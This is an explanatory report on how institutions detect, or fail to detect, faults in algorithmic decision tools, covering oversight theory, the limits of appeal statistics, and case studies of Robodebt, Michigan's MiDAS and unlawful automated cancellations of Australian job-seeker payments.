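# Whether institutions that use algorithmic decision support detect their own failures in time

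## How an institution learns that its decision tool is failing

A decision support tool is software that flags, scores or sorts cases for an institution, or makes calculations about them, whether or not a person signs the final decision. In a benefit office, it may calculate a claimant's payment or pick out claims for a fraud check. In a criminal court, it may give the judge a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence before trial. In a hospital, it may warn a nurse when a patient's records show signs of a dangerous infection. Many government tools mainly help staff prioritise their work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, found a large subset with this stated role. Analysts still decide whether to open an investigation or dismiss a flag, but the software has already influenced which cases get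 their attention.

These tools fail in fairly ordinary ways, such as when a programmer misreads a rule, a data feed stops updating, or an office cuts the staff who used to check the results. Somebody close to the work may notice within days, but the institution may not learn of it, because the person who notices often can't switch the tool off.

In what follows, an alert is any signal that something may be wrong, such as an automatic message, a staff query, a complaint, an appeal or an audit finding. A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong. Escalating an alert means passing it to someone with more authority.

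### The alert chain

Before an institution can fix a failure, an alert has to arise, and people have to record it, pool it with similar alerts, escalate it, and act on it. This sequence is the alert chain, and it can break at any step.

An alert can arise only if a person or a program is in a position to see that a result is wrong. A claimant who receives a plausible but incorrect amount may be unable to tell. Some people do not know that software played a part. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms and reports that many owners did not announce a system publicly until it was in use. Inside the institution, staff may trust the output too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

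Recording fails for more human reasons. The classic evidence comes from hospitals and concerns missing supplies and broken equipment, not software. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examined how nurses respond to small problems. According to Psych Safety's summary, the study analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for nursing excellence, and counted 194 process failures. The typical response was "first-order" problem solving, in which the nurse found the missing item and carried on. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, a PSQH article on the same line of research, reports that 7% of nurses at least communicated the problem, and mentions only one instance in which anyone changed the system to prevent a recurrence. Tucker did not blame the nurses. She told the Harvard Gazette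 (2002) that caring for the individual patient took everything they had, and that the hospitals had no mechanism for learning from individual failures.

Employees also hold back information about problems when speaking up seems risky or futile, according to research cited in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026). The paper concludes that a durable record with names attached is more useful to the organisation but may make people less willing to contribute to it. A better logging system therefore may not produce more alerts.

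Pooling reports matters because a single one is usually weak evidence and may reflect only a clerk's typing error. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer it. This process is built around the single complaint, but academics who later analysed the complaints together found troubling trends. The vaccine reporting system, by contrast, is designed to catch patterns. Officials look for side effects that people report more often than the baseline would predict, rather than drawing conclusions from any one report.

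Even an institution that pools reports well can group them by the wrong categories. Doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination early on, but only later analysis showed that the extra risk fell on younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by group would have shown this sooner. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) provides some evidence that this can be done with comparatively few reports, which were enough for its algorithm to correctly identify the disproportionately harmed groups in tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions.

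One Dutch city shows how an institution might fail to pool complaints about a decision tool. Complaints about the city's benefit-eligibility software go to the caseworker on the case, and its impact assessment noted that no one tracked error metrics. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) warn that a systematic fault could therefore go unnoticed, though they did not observe this happening.

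Escalation can stall even when someone has spotted the pattern. The finding may sit with a team that has no authority over the tool, or with a vendor whose contract covers crashes but not bad decisions. It may also have no clear bearing on the targets of the people above. A manager whose targets concern processing speed, for example, has little reason to act on a memo about accuracy. *Understanding and diagnosing when feedback loops become resistant to external evidence*, a conceptual essay by McGill, describes organisations where evidence loses influence when it does not translate into the dominant metric.

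Even after a failure is found, people with the power to act sometimes don't. Johnson and colleagues found that some system owners attacked their critics' evidence, and others took months or years to respond at all. Acting involves both stopping or correcting the process and reviewing the decisions already made, but most owners in the study who abandoned a system after deploying it never did that review.

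### Where alerts come from

Automatic monitoring is in principle the quickest way for an institution to learn that its tool is failing. A program can count how many cases the tool flags each week, how many records arrive with fields missing, and how often staff override the tool by departing from its recommendation. A sudden jump in any of these can trigger an alert without anyone needing the courage or spare time to report a problem. But the program tracks only what somebody thought to measure, and if the alert threshold is too sensitive, it produces so many false alarms that staff stop reading them.

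Staff see individual cases up close and can recognise an absurd result that no one wrote a check for, but each of them sees only a small share of the cases. They may also be reluctant to challenge the tool. A participant in de Troya and colleagues' workshops suggested that caseworkers might feel pressure not to disagree with it, because they would have to write a justification for quality assurance staff, who routinely check the institution's decisions against a standard. If that is right, checks aimed at overrides discourage the disagreements that would reveal a faulty tool, and they do not examine cases where a caseworker agreed with a wrong answer.

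The people affected know facts that no file contains, such as having reported a change of address that was never recorded. They call, complain and appeal. They also talk to each other, often in places the institution does not monitor. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied Reddit discussions among people applying for Canadian visas, where the immigration department uses a tool to triage applications by risk. Applicants pool their experiences, comparing outcomes and trying to reconstruct the criteria, but their theories may well be wrong and no official is obliged to read them.

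Outside auditors, courts, journalists and researchers have leverage that the other sources mostly lack. In Johnson and colleagues' cases, highly visible criticism was much more likely to get a timely response. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop using a tool, but this typically took years, and one Idaho suit took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time. Outsiders also tend to get involved late, because a journalist or lawyer usually needs someone else's complaint to start from.

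### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists worked on a version of this problem long before decision tools were common. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees the agencies to which it delegates power. Magazinnik summarises both in an MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*. "Police patrol" oversight is centralised, active and direct: Congress reads documents, commissions studies, sends observers and holds hearings to find faults. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to do the watching. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain.

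McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because patrols take a lot of resources and mostly turn up no problems. Alarms shift the work of monitoring onto others and direct attention to what constituents care about. The two concluded, optimistically, that a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may be doing plenty of it.

The distinction between police patrols and fire alarms applies fairly well to decision tools. Quality assurance samples and planned audits are patrols, while complaints, appeals and staff warnings are fire alarms. The theory's optimism about alarms is less applicable because it depends on interest groups that have the means to notice harm and publicise it. An institution that relies on alarms alone will hear mainly from people who are able to raise them. Someone whose housing payment is forty pounds short has no trade association, may not realise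 that the payment is short, and may reasonably fear annoying the office that pays the rent.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, are more cautious than the 1984 paper. A legislator can monitor an agency directly, rely on the agency's own report, or listen to an informed third party. But direct monitoring takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save, the agency knows the most but may be reluctant to tell, and third parties may distort the truth in their own interest. They argue that delegation amounts to abdication when the person delegating cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones, even if that person still has the formal power to reward and punish. A manager who has the authority to suspend a tool but cannot tell its good decisions from its bad ones is in much the same position.

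### One-sided feedback and the appeals count

Waiting for alarms can also mislead an institution when feedback is one-sided, meaning that it learns the true outcome only for some decisions, such as those that the tool flagged or that someone appealed. Researchers usually call this the "selective labels" problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it through bail. A risk tool predicts what a defendant would do if released, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A wrongful release can show up as a new offence, possibly in the newspapers, but a wrongful detention leaves no trace in the data, because the defendant had no chance to show that release would have been harmless. In fraud screening, the hidden errors are instead the frauds that the tool missed, since an investigation can clear someone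 whom it flagged wrongly.

Retraining the tool only on cases whose outcomes are observed can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example with a model that has one adjustable number and accepts every case scoring at or above zero. Once deployed, the model accepts only cases of one type, and all of these turn out well. Judged on these cases, a larger value always looks better, so retraining raises the number to its maximum. The data contain no evidence against this change because the outcomes of rejected cases are never observed.

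Appeals are the most familiar form of one-sided feedback, and they can greatly understate the error rate. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions and 10,000 of them are wrong. Of the people wronged, 3% (300) appeal, and 70% of those appeals succeed. Managers see 210 reversals, while the other 9,790 errors stand. Reversals are 0.21% of all decisions, so someone who took that for the error rate would believe the office gets 99.8% of its cases right, when the true figure is 90%.

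What managers observe is a product:

reversals = decisions × error rate × share of wronged people who appeal × share of those who win

Institutions know how many decisions they make and can count how many are appealed and how many appeals succeed. They do not know the error rate or the share of wronged people who appeal, and very different combinations of the two give the same number of successful appeals. The table shows variations of the example, assuming that appeals against correct decisions always fail.

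| Wrong decisions out of 100,000 | Share of wronged people who appeal | Appeals against correct decisions | Reversals | Success rate of all appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 0 | 210 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0 | 210 | 70% |
| 30,000 | 1% | 0 | 210 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 900 | 210 | 17.5% |

Two offices can therefore report the same appeal statistics even if one gets 1% of its decisions wrong and the other 30%. The number of reversals can also fall without any change in accuracy. If a new form or a shorter deadline cuts the appeal rate from 3% to 1% in the original example, reversals drop from 210 to 70, which might easily look like an improvement.

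The success rate is no better as an estimate of the error rate, because it depends on who chooses to appeal as well as on how often the office is wrong. In the bottom row the error rate is still 10%, as in the original example, but 900 people with correct decisions also appeal and lose, so the success rate falls from 70% to 17.5%.

A high rate of successful appeals is still a warning, because although some reversals rest on new evidence, the others correct mistakes that got past every internal check. Unlike a clerk's slip in one file, a faulty rule in a program affects everyone in the same position, including those who did not appeal. The reasons given in the reversals therefore matter more than their number, since ten successful appeals on the same ground could mean thousands of wrong decisions.

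To measure its actual error rate, an institution has to examine decisions that nobody complained about, ideally a random sample. *Auditing Executive Discretion* makes a related argument about government officials in general. It argues that relying on court review lets some officials leave mistakes uncorrected, and it proposes auditing a sample of decisions instead. Such audits are a form of what *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) called "police patrol" oversight, and they carry the same expense.

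### Error, overload and delay

A decision tool can fail by overloading staff as well as by giving wrong answers. Overload occurs when cases or alerts arrive faster than staff can handle them, and even a perfectly accurate tool can cause it by flagging more genuine problems than the office has people to deal with. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, which may conflict. For example, making a tool more sensitive so that it misses fewer cases will usually lengthen the queue.

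Overload should be the easier of the two to detect, because a growing backlog is visible without knowing the true outcome of any case. But overload also makes problems less likely to be reported, because the people who would record and escalate them are often behind on their cases. Staff in a hurry are also more likely to accept whatever the tool recommends. This can produce errors, which lead to complaints that add to the backlog.

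Two measures describe how quickly an institution reacts. Detection time runs from the start of harm until someone with the power to stop it knows about it. Response time runs from then until the institution pauses or corrects the process. Detection time keeps running when a caseworker discovers the harm but lacks the power to stop it, or when someone with that power receives a report but does not open it.

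If the office in the appeals example makes its 100,000 decisions over a year, it sends out about 830 wrong ones each month. In this hypothetical case, the fault begins on 1 January and a caseworker spots it in the second week, but the director doesn't learn of it until the end of June and suspends the tool at the end of September. Detection time is six months and response time is three, and about 7,500 people have received wrong decisions. If the caseworker's alert had reached the director by the end of January, and the director had still taken three months to act, about 3,300 people would have received wrong decisions.

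Measurements of this kind are scarce. Johnson and colleagues come closest, with month-by-month timelines for their 40 campaigns. Some owners dropped an algorithm within hours of the discovery of harm, while other systems went on causing harm for years. Oregon's human services department piloted a child-maltreatment prediction tool for four years, then decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. However, "discovery" in their study generally means when information became public and drew wide criticism, and officials may have known well before that. They also chose cases with enough public documentation to build a timeline. This excluded failures that nobody noticed, so the sample cannot show how long the longest detection times are.

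## Robodebt in Australia: tribunal rulings and legal advice that did not stop the scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. Software compared the earnings people reported to the benefit office with those their employers reported to the tax office, and treated unexplained differences as overpayments. The government raised about A$1.73 billion in debts this way against some 433,000 people. The method was unlawful, and officials had received written legal advice to that effect before the scheme began, but they kept using it until November 2019.

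Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Social Services handled benefit law and policy. The Department of Human Services ran the benefit office, Centrelink, and devised and operated the scheme.

### How averaging produced debts

The law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The tax data gave only a total for a longer period, often with no record of when in that period the person had worked. Human Services divided the total equally among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. Kyrou (2024), a federal judge who then headed the tribunal for benefit appeals, explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that averaging works for a full-time employee on a steady wage but not for students and casual workers, whose income varies.

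Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The software averages their annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit. Assuming for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the supposed overpayment is A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 over 13 fortnights. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the bill to A$7,150 for a person who owes nothing.

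Before Robodebt, Human Services seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income had been regular. Compliance officers followed up the strongest mismatches by hand, often asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure, and the department used averaging by default for anyone who did not reply. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not reply, far above the rate assumed in the budget. In the scheme's last three financial years, the department used averaging in 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated, although officials called it a last resort.

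### Warnings before and after the launch

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes who received each warning and how the Commission judged their explanations.

The earliest evidence came from Human Services itself. In 2014, its staff compared averaged debts with debts officers had calculated manually, and just over 95% of the averaged amounts were different. This figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have been alarming for a tool meant only to calculate debts. In December 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

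Social Services apparently did not share the legal advice it had requested with Human Services before the launch. A Social Services lawyer who later reviewed the files found no evidence that anyone had done so, SBS reported. Human Services still learned of the objection in January 2015, when Social Services sent it a list of concerns about the proposal. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, passed the list to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Within days he had produced a draft that did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. The Commission concluded that Human Services had responded to the objection by removing the wording that prompted it.

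Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing paper on the proposal in February 2015. The Commission found that the paper included advice that averaging would need new legislation. A month later, Cabinet's budget committee received a version of the proposal that omitted averaging, with an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income. Ministers who had not followed the proposal's development therefore approved it without seeing the legal advice.

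The two officials who developed the idea said the department had always used averaging. They relied on a section of the law that allowed it only in specific circumstances, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the wider use was unlawful. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, accepted that the Cabinet paper could mislead and called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Commission did not believe her and found she had stayed silent because Morrison wanted the proposal and the promised savings were impossible without averaging. Morrison said officials had told him that averaging was an established practice. The Commission rejected that evidence as untrue and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal problem had disappeared.

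Human Services started the scheme on 1 July 2015, with staff doing the steps manually, and moved it online in 2016. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for Campbell, but according to an email that November, it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Commission could not tell whether she had preferred to hear the results orally or whether her subordinates were afraid to give her bad news.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that the new process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her assistant director and director, but the scheme continued. A year later, as newspapers reported many complaints, Campbell, the head of the department, emailed all staff to say that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. Taylor wrote to Campbell the same day, but the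 Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her warning.

By then the scheme had also overloaded the department. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, and the volume of complaints strained the staff and systems that handled them. Much of the public argument was about the share of letters that ended in a debt. That share could not show how often the scheme was wrong, because debts calculated by averaging could be wrong too. The department put it at about 80% for letters sent in the second half of 2016, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The Commission thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017.

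### Rulings that applied to one person at a time

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside the department's decision. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, did so in a Robodebt case, holding that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. According to Kyrou, Carney had required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department's written submissions skipped two of the questions, and it sent no one to the hearing.

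Carney's reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, but his ruling cancelled only the debt in that case. First-tier decisions did not bind other tribunal members, so the department could go on treating its other debts as valid. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions, so other applicants and their advisers could not easily find them. A second-tier review would usually have produced a published decision, and a Federal Court judgment would have carried much more weight, but someone had to apply for either one. A claimant who had won had no reason to apply, and the department chose not to.

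The department's head of appeals included the ruling in a list of cases she sent to its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, who had the list by 18 May 2017. The ruling was listed as having no grounds for appeal. The head of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting that Carney was right, but she had not sought advice on what his decision meant for other debts. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in tribunal decisions. The Commission attributed the appeals branch's inaction to the department's culture, but the inaction was also partly calculated. In May 2018 a recommendation not to challenge another ruling included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

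Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case. Although almost four in five of these decisions went against the department, it took the disagreement among them as permission to continue. It lost only about one case for every thousand people who received debts, so the number of losses alone would not have looked alarming. The department learned of the problem from the tribunal's reasons, but it did not pass those reasons on to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

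### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 that covered whether the scheme was lawful. The acting secretary of Human Services had just asked for legal advice on averaging and discovered that the department had never obtained any. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) quotes a 10 January email in which a department lawyer, Mark Gladman, told a colleague that the argument in favour was "weak". The Commission found that Campbell then told staff to stop work on the request out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

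When officials from the Department of Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January, they did not mention the department's 2014 legal opinion. They then asked one of the lawyers who had written it for another opinion, and she now advised that income averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Commission found that this advice was legally wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. On 23 February the department sent the Ombudsman the new advice but not the 2014 opinion.

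The Ombudsman's staff nearly found the problem anyway. Human Services had given them Morrison's 2015 briefing paper, which referred to legislative change, and they asked Social Services to explain. On 1 March, Social Services supplied both legal opinions but falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had decided to withhold the 2014 advice. She had told the Commission that she could not recall who made the decision, and that it might have been her or a colleague.

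Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, did not know about the 2014 advice when he signed a letter telling the Ombudsman that the scheme met legislative requirements. The Commission accepted that he could rely on staff to draft his letters, but not that he could publicly vouch for the whole scheme's legality without asking whether his department held any advice on it. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight in his April 2017 report, which both departments kept citing as evidence that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman had depended on the agencies for his evidence, and his report made later warnings easier to dismiss.

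Campbell received two more warnings that year. She had hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems, and the Commission found that she decided the firm should not deliver its nearly finished, critical report. In July the barrister Peter Hanks questioned the scheme's legality at a conference of administrative lawyers. A Human Services lawyer emailed notes during the talk, and Musolino sent Campbell a summary that evening. Campbell's solicitors argued that no lawyer had proposed any action to her, but the Commission did not accept this argument.

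### Advice left in draft

Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services, had played no part in creating the scheme. In March 2018, after hearing about one of Carney's rulings, she asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no, and later assured her that the scheme was lawful. The Commission considered it reasonable for a new secretary to rely on her chief counsel. It thought Musolino was in a difficult position, because frank advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why she had not given it in 2017. The longer people stay silent about a failing tool, the harder it can become for them to speak up, because each new warning also exposes those who ignored earlier ones.

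Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. Her first request to seek outside advice was refused. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, approved a later request, and on 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that did not support averaging. Lumley's team pressed for a briefing to the minister, and Essex agreed in September that they should prepare one. Lumley compiled a folder of all the legal advice on the scheme and followed up again in December.

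The department paid the firm's invoice but never asked it to finalise the draft advice. Essex said she had told two senior colleagues about it, but both denied this and the Commission believed them. The Commission suggested that she had dithered because the advice would be very awkward for Campbell, who by then was head of Social Services. Campbell said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The department's lawyers had let the officials who requested the advice decide what to do with it, so the response to a problem affecting hundreds of thousands of debts depended on one branch manager. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that within three months of receiving draft advice, a department should either have it finalised or record why not.

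### How the scheme ended

Madeleine Masterton, a recipient with legal representation, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Unlike the tribunal, the court could settle the question of law in public. On 27 March the government's solicitors advised in a draft that she had good prospects. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported that the department dropped her debt and so avoided a ruling. Earlier in March, Leon had told the Ombudsman that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain" and persuaded him to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report. She did not correct her statement after receiving the solicitors' draft.

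Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government's solicitors had recommended getting an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, but officials took five months to prepare the request. The opinion arrived on 24 September and went against averaging. Leon did not give it to her minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October, and Social Services received it only on 7 November. Meanwhile, another barrister had advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim. Robert ordered an end to averaging on 8 November and announced it on 19 November. The government conceded the Amato case later that month.

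The Commission found no bad faith in Leon's delay and thought it might reflect a culture that discouraged bad news. It was harsher on Robert, finding that officials had told him about the solicitors' advice on 4 July and that he then kept defending the scheme in public with figures he knew could not be right. Robert said Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend government programs. The Commission replied that nothing compels a minister to make statements he knows to be false.

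How long detection took depends on who counts as having the power to stop the scheme. If only Robert counts, detection took four years and the response another four months. If Campbell, who ran the department, also counts, detection took at most 19 months and the response more than 33 months. By late January 2017 she knew about the staff warnings, the request for legal advice and the reason it was dangerous. The second reading fits the Commission's findings much better, and it suggests that faster reporting to the top would have achieved little unless someone there wanted to know about the problems.

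### Compensation and accountability

The government refunded about A$746 million to 381,000 people, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). It had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

Recipients shared about A$112 million from a class action that the government settled in 2021. Their lawyers reopened the case because of evidence revealed at the Royal Commission, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

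The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that two of them, Withnell and Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four did not. The *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Withnell misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Wilson misled the Ombudsman or tried to. It did not recommend prosecuting either of them, because key admissions they had made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court.

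The two inquiries disagree on some points, including whether Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet. The Royal Commission believed he had, but the anti-corruption body was not satisfied of this and thought he might by then have been persuaded that no new law was necessary. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argued that the later findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice.

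Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. But he concedes that the department could have avoided a decision by the new senior panel by offering to settle, roughly as it did with Masterton.

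### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake a little earlier. From October 2013, its unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. In many cases, the system also issued the finding and the penalty with no person involved. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS wrongly flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims.

The error rates that people quote for MiDAS come from two reviews of different groups of cases. The agency carried out the first with the US Department of Labor, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives its counts. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the counts for the second.

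| Percentage | Share of what | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Fraud findings that the state had re-examined by late 2016 | 20,965 of 22,427 |
| 39% | All findings flagged from October 2013 to August 2015, counting only the errors known by late 2016 | 20,965 of 53,633 |
| 70% | Fraud penalties that the recipient had not appealed, reviewed by August 2017 | about 44,000 of more than 62,000 |

The 93% figure covers only the first batch of cases reviewed, so it does not show that 93% of everyone the system accused was innocent. Without knowing how the agency chose that batch, nobody could assume the same rate for the more than 31,000 flagged cases still unreviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a review of all the remaining cases. The second review covered more cases than the system had flagged in those two years,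 so it must have included some from outside the original group.

The 70% is perhaps the more useful number, because it comes from people who never appealed. About 44,000 wrong penalties stood until the agency went back and checked. Appeals led to very few of the corrections. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for the reversals made by May 2017 and attributes just 0.5% to cases that the state's hearing system had sent back for reconsideration. Australia's departments never did a check like Michigan's while Robodebt was running, although the 2014 comparison had shown them how.

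Michigan stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, 22 months after it began. Claimants had challenged the practice in federal court, and in a February 2017 settlement the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency committed to the changes it had already made, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency took another two years to finish reviewing its earlier decisions.

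### What court files can reveal

Lawsuits are one of the few sources of detailed evidence about failures like these. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 US federal and state court dockets (case files) about disability, unemployment or food benefits that an algorithm had helped to decide. She found that results departed from the law when legal requirements were translated incorrectly into computer logic.

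Robodebt and MiDAS both fit this description. Australian law required a figure for what a person had earned in a given fortnight, but the program substituted an average. In Michigan, one reason the agency gave for reversing fraud findings was that there had been no overpayment, and a finding of fraud requires one. Court files are a good place to find such errors because the parties have to set out what the law requires and what the agency did. The judge may also order the agency to hand over rules and internal documents that claimants could not otherwise see.

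Like appeals, lawsuits cannot provide a failure rate, because people sue only if they know something is wrong and can find a lawyer. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes fraud-detection systems as opaque and largely unaccountable to the people they affect, which makes both conditions harder to meet. Claimants are also unlikely to sue over errors in their favour. An agency that expects to lose can settle or drop its claim before the court rules on the tool, as Human Services did with Masterton.

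## Australian job-seeker penalties: checks that missed a change in the law

In April 2022, less than three years after the government abandoned Robodebt, another Australian benefit system began producing unlawful decisions. Parliament had changed the rule for cancelling a job seeker's payment, but officials and their software kept applying the old one. Over the next 27 months they cancelled the payments of 964 people without taking a step that the law now required. Robodebt's managers had received plenty of warnings, but nobody seems to have spotted this fault for 17 months, even though both agencies involved routinely checked such decisions.

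The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, decides on penalties and pays the benefits.

### Demerits, zones and penalties

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks in return, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for failing to do so. For most job seekers, a contracted employment service provider sets the tasks and records any failures.

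Everyone starts in the "Green Zone". A person who fails to meet a requirement without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the "Warning Zone". After three demerits, the provider interviews them to check whether the tasks are suitable. After five demerits within six months, Services Australia makes its own assessment. People it considers able to meet their requirements enter the "Penalty Zone", and the others return to the Green Zone.

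In the Penalty Zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. At the third, Services Australia cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. A person who goes three months without a failure returns to the Green Zone.

### From "must" to "may"

Before April 2022, the law required Services Australia to cancel a person's payment at the third failure if they had no reasonable excuse. An officer considered the excuse and, if it was not good enough, recorded the failure on the computer. The software then cancelled the payment immediately. No legal decision remained at that point, so automating this last step did no harm.

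An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may" in the rule on cancelling job seekers' payments. An officer who had rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the circumstances. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as the officer recorded the failure, and officers did not consider whether cancellation was the right response. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were contrary to law.

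The missing step probably changed the result for most of the people affected. DEWR later reviewed all 985 cancellations (some people had more than one) and chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payment under a lawful decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total, by 1 December 2025. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, which an officer exercising discretion could have taken into account.

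### A question asked a year early

Services Australia queried the wording before it became law. In April 2021, DEWR sent it a draft of the bill and explained that replacing "must" with "may" would add flexibility, but that DEWR did not want to change how the process worked. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing practice and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman found no further questions from Services Australia and no record of how it had satisfied itself about the change.

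The right agency sent this alert to the right department, and it concerned the word that mattered, almost a year before the first unlawful cancellation. DEWR replied by explaining what it intended, but that did not settle what the new wording required.

DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers, who later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions", assumed that the policy staff understood what it would mean in practice. As a result, nobody considered the legal question of how a discretion would work in a system that cancelled payments automatically.

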